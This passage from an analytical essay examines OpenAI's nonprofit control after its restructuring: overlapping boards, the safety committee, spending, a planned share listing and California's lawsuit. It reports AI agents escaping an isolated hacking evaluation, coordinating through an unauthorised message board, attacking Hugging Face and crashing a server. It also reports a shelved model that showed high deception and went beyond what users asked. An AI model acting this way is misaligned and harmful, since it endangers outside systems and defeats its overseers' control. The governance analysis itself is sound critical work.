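Their count of 20 concessions is a little high. One commitment restates duties that the nonprofit's directors already owed it under Delaware law, and another is that the nonprofit will carry out its charitable purpose. But the rule on safety decisions and the notice requirement gave the states something they could enforce.

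Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was much harsher. He considered the nonprofit's control illusory, and on the day of the settlement he called the restructuring "impermissible" because it put the nonprofit beneath the for-profit. This is hard to defend as a description of the legal terms, since the nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors, block a sale and stop a release. His objection is stronger as a prediction that the nonprofit's directors would not use those powers against a company they also ran.

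Not For Private Gain raised a related possibility in a footnote. If most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, their power to choose the PBC's board protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft but does little for the public. The footnote cites a Financial Times report of 17 February 2025, a week after Musk's bid, that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit. The newspaper suggested these might be meant to fend off a hostile takeover.

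That report suggests that well before the April petitions, OpenAI was thinking about leaving the nonprofit with unusual power over the company to guard against takeovers, a reason that had little to do with its mission. But OpenAI was only considering the idea, and a takeover defence need not have included the safety powers that the states later secured. The report doesn't show that the board had abandoned the December plan by February.

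### Nine directors on both boards

When the recapitalization closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two banking executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that both men run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website.

On 9 September OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join only the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might endanger people.

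In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that humans might irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026) reported that OpenAI was facing renewed scrutiny at the time because its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

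Christiano's appointment gave the nonprofit its second separate director about seven weeks before the deadline. It clearly met Delaware's version of the commitment, which requires two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. Under California's memorandum, one "current" nonprofit director besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano would not count. No one appears to have publicly objected to his appointment on that ground, and the word may have meant a director in office at the deadline.

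The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still served on both boards. A majority of the full board is six, so the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of those nine to join them to dismiss a PBC director. Those four would be voting to remove a fellow PBC director, or possibly themselves.

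The report card also criticizes directors' outside investments, citing documents from Musk's trial. Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. About two months after the California memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. A stake in a supplier does not prove that its owner influenced the contract, and a director can withdraw from a decision. But Altman and D'Angelo sit on the board that is supposed to supervise the company for the public.

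OpenAI does not accept that the two roles necessarily conflict. It says on its website that the structure is meant to make its mission and its commercial success "advance together". The memorandum gives more weight to the risk of conflict and requires directors on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties, although the PBC's own compliance chief helps provide it.

### A charity with few staff

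A part-time board needs people who can examine what the company tells it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to run its grant programmes. The nonprofit still had no chief executive. The agreement on resources is not public, so OpenAI could have been providing staff to the safety committee without announcing it.

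Testimony at the 2026 trial by Taylor, the chair of both boards, added to the critics' concern. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role. Even so, he left out its responsibility for safety, which the attorneys general had worked hardest to preserve.

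The nonprofit has also spent slowly relative to its wealth. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.5 percent of a stake that was worth close to $200 billion by September. A private foundation would have to pay out about 5 percent, or $10 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is not legally a private foundation. Most of its wealth is in shares that are not publicly traded, which makes rapid spending harder.

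Orson Aguilar, who helped lead the California coalition against the December plan, asked in the Chronicle whether the organisation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The nonprofit's hiring gives some reason to ask, but the safety committee's conduct is a better test of control than how quickly the nonprofit makes grants.

### Has the safety committee used its power?

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence that it has. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody at the company had resisted. He was testifying under oath, but as the committee's chair he had an interest in showing that it worked.

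Not For Private Gain counted this as compliance with the memorandum but noted that the public did not know when or why the committee had acted. The committee had its powers for more than a year before the October 2025 settlement, so both delays may have come before it. If they did, they show that the nonprofit had working control over releases and that this control was worth preserving, but they don't show that the nonprofit has used it under the new structure.

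A harder test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

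In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI said that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their abilities fully, and that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. It also said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

Decisions about how to contain and monitor these models were safety decisions, so the mission-only rule should have governed them. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that rule, which seems fair. The attack shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but people can make bad safety decisions without considering profits. If nobody told the committee about the warning signs, the problem was that its powers depended on information the company controlled.

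On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision, saying the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Ray's article does not mention the nonprofit or its committee, and no other public account appears to give either a part in the decision.

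The committee may still have been involved. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to a TechCrunch article that InternetUA translated into Ukrainian earlier that month. Employees may also have stopped the model because they expected the committee to reject it, or they may have followed the company's own standards without considering the nonprofit. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks before, but without an account from someone involved, the timing doesn't show that he influenced the decision. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a valuable product, but not that the nonprofit made it do so.

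The report card also complains, less convincingly, that OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax return for 2024 no longer included the word "safely". But the mission that binds the directors is in the certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum required OpenAI to leave that mission unchanged. Not For Private Gain found no public change to it since the restructuring.

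### Selling shares to the public

According to several reports in 2026, OpenAI planned to list its shares on a stock exchange in 2027 or sooner. The PBC could do this without ending nonprofit control, as long as the nonprofit keeps its Class N shares. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the rights attached to those shares, and the safety committee's contract, would survive a listing.

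A stock market listing would put new pressure on the nonprofit's directors even if the documents stayed the same. The company would have many more shareholders watching its quarterly results, and under Delaware law a holder of $2 million of shares could sue over the balancing duty. A director who delayed a model for safety reasons would have a good defence, because the certificate bars her from considering the share price. She would have less protection if she put the mission first in a decision outside the safety rule.

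The sale could also make the nonprofit's control easier to study. A company selling shares to the public has to describe the rights that come with the shares, along with the company's important risks and contracts. OpenAI would probably have to explain the nonprofit's powers more fully than it has so far, and it might have to disclose the safety committee's contract.

### California sues the Foundation

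On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

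Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The caption does not cite the charity laws under which his office reviewed the restructuring, and the introduction refers to the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI". The suit is therefore not a direct claim that the nonprofit's directors betrayed their mission or broke the October agreement. The memorandum did not bar the suit, because both sides had kept their rights in any other litigation.

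Naming the Foundation still matters. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's conduct just because they own part of it, so the state may have to show that the nonprofit took part in that conduct or was responsible for preventing it. The powers the nonprofit kept could help Bonta show this. OpenAI could answer that the company's employees ran the tests, but the more it distances the nonprofit from their decisions, the harder it will be to argue that the nonprofit controlled safety.

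The complaint quotes a warning about catastrophic loss of control and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board. The state is also in an unusual position, because Bonta's office supervises the nonprofit on behalf of the public, and any penalty the Foundation pays will reduce the money available for its charitable work.
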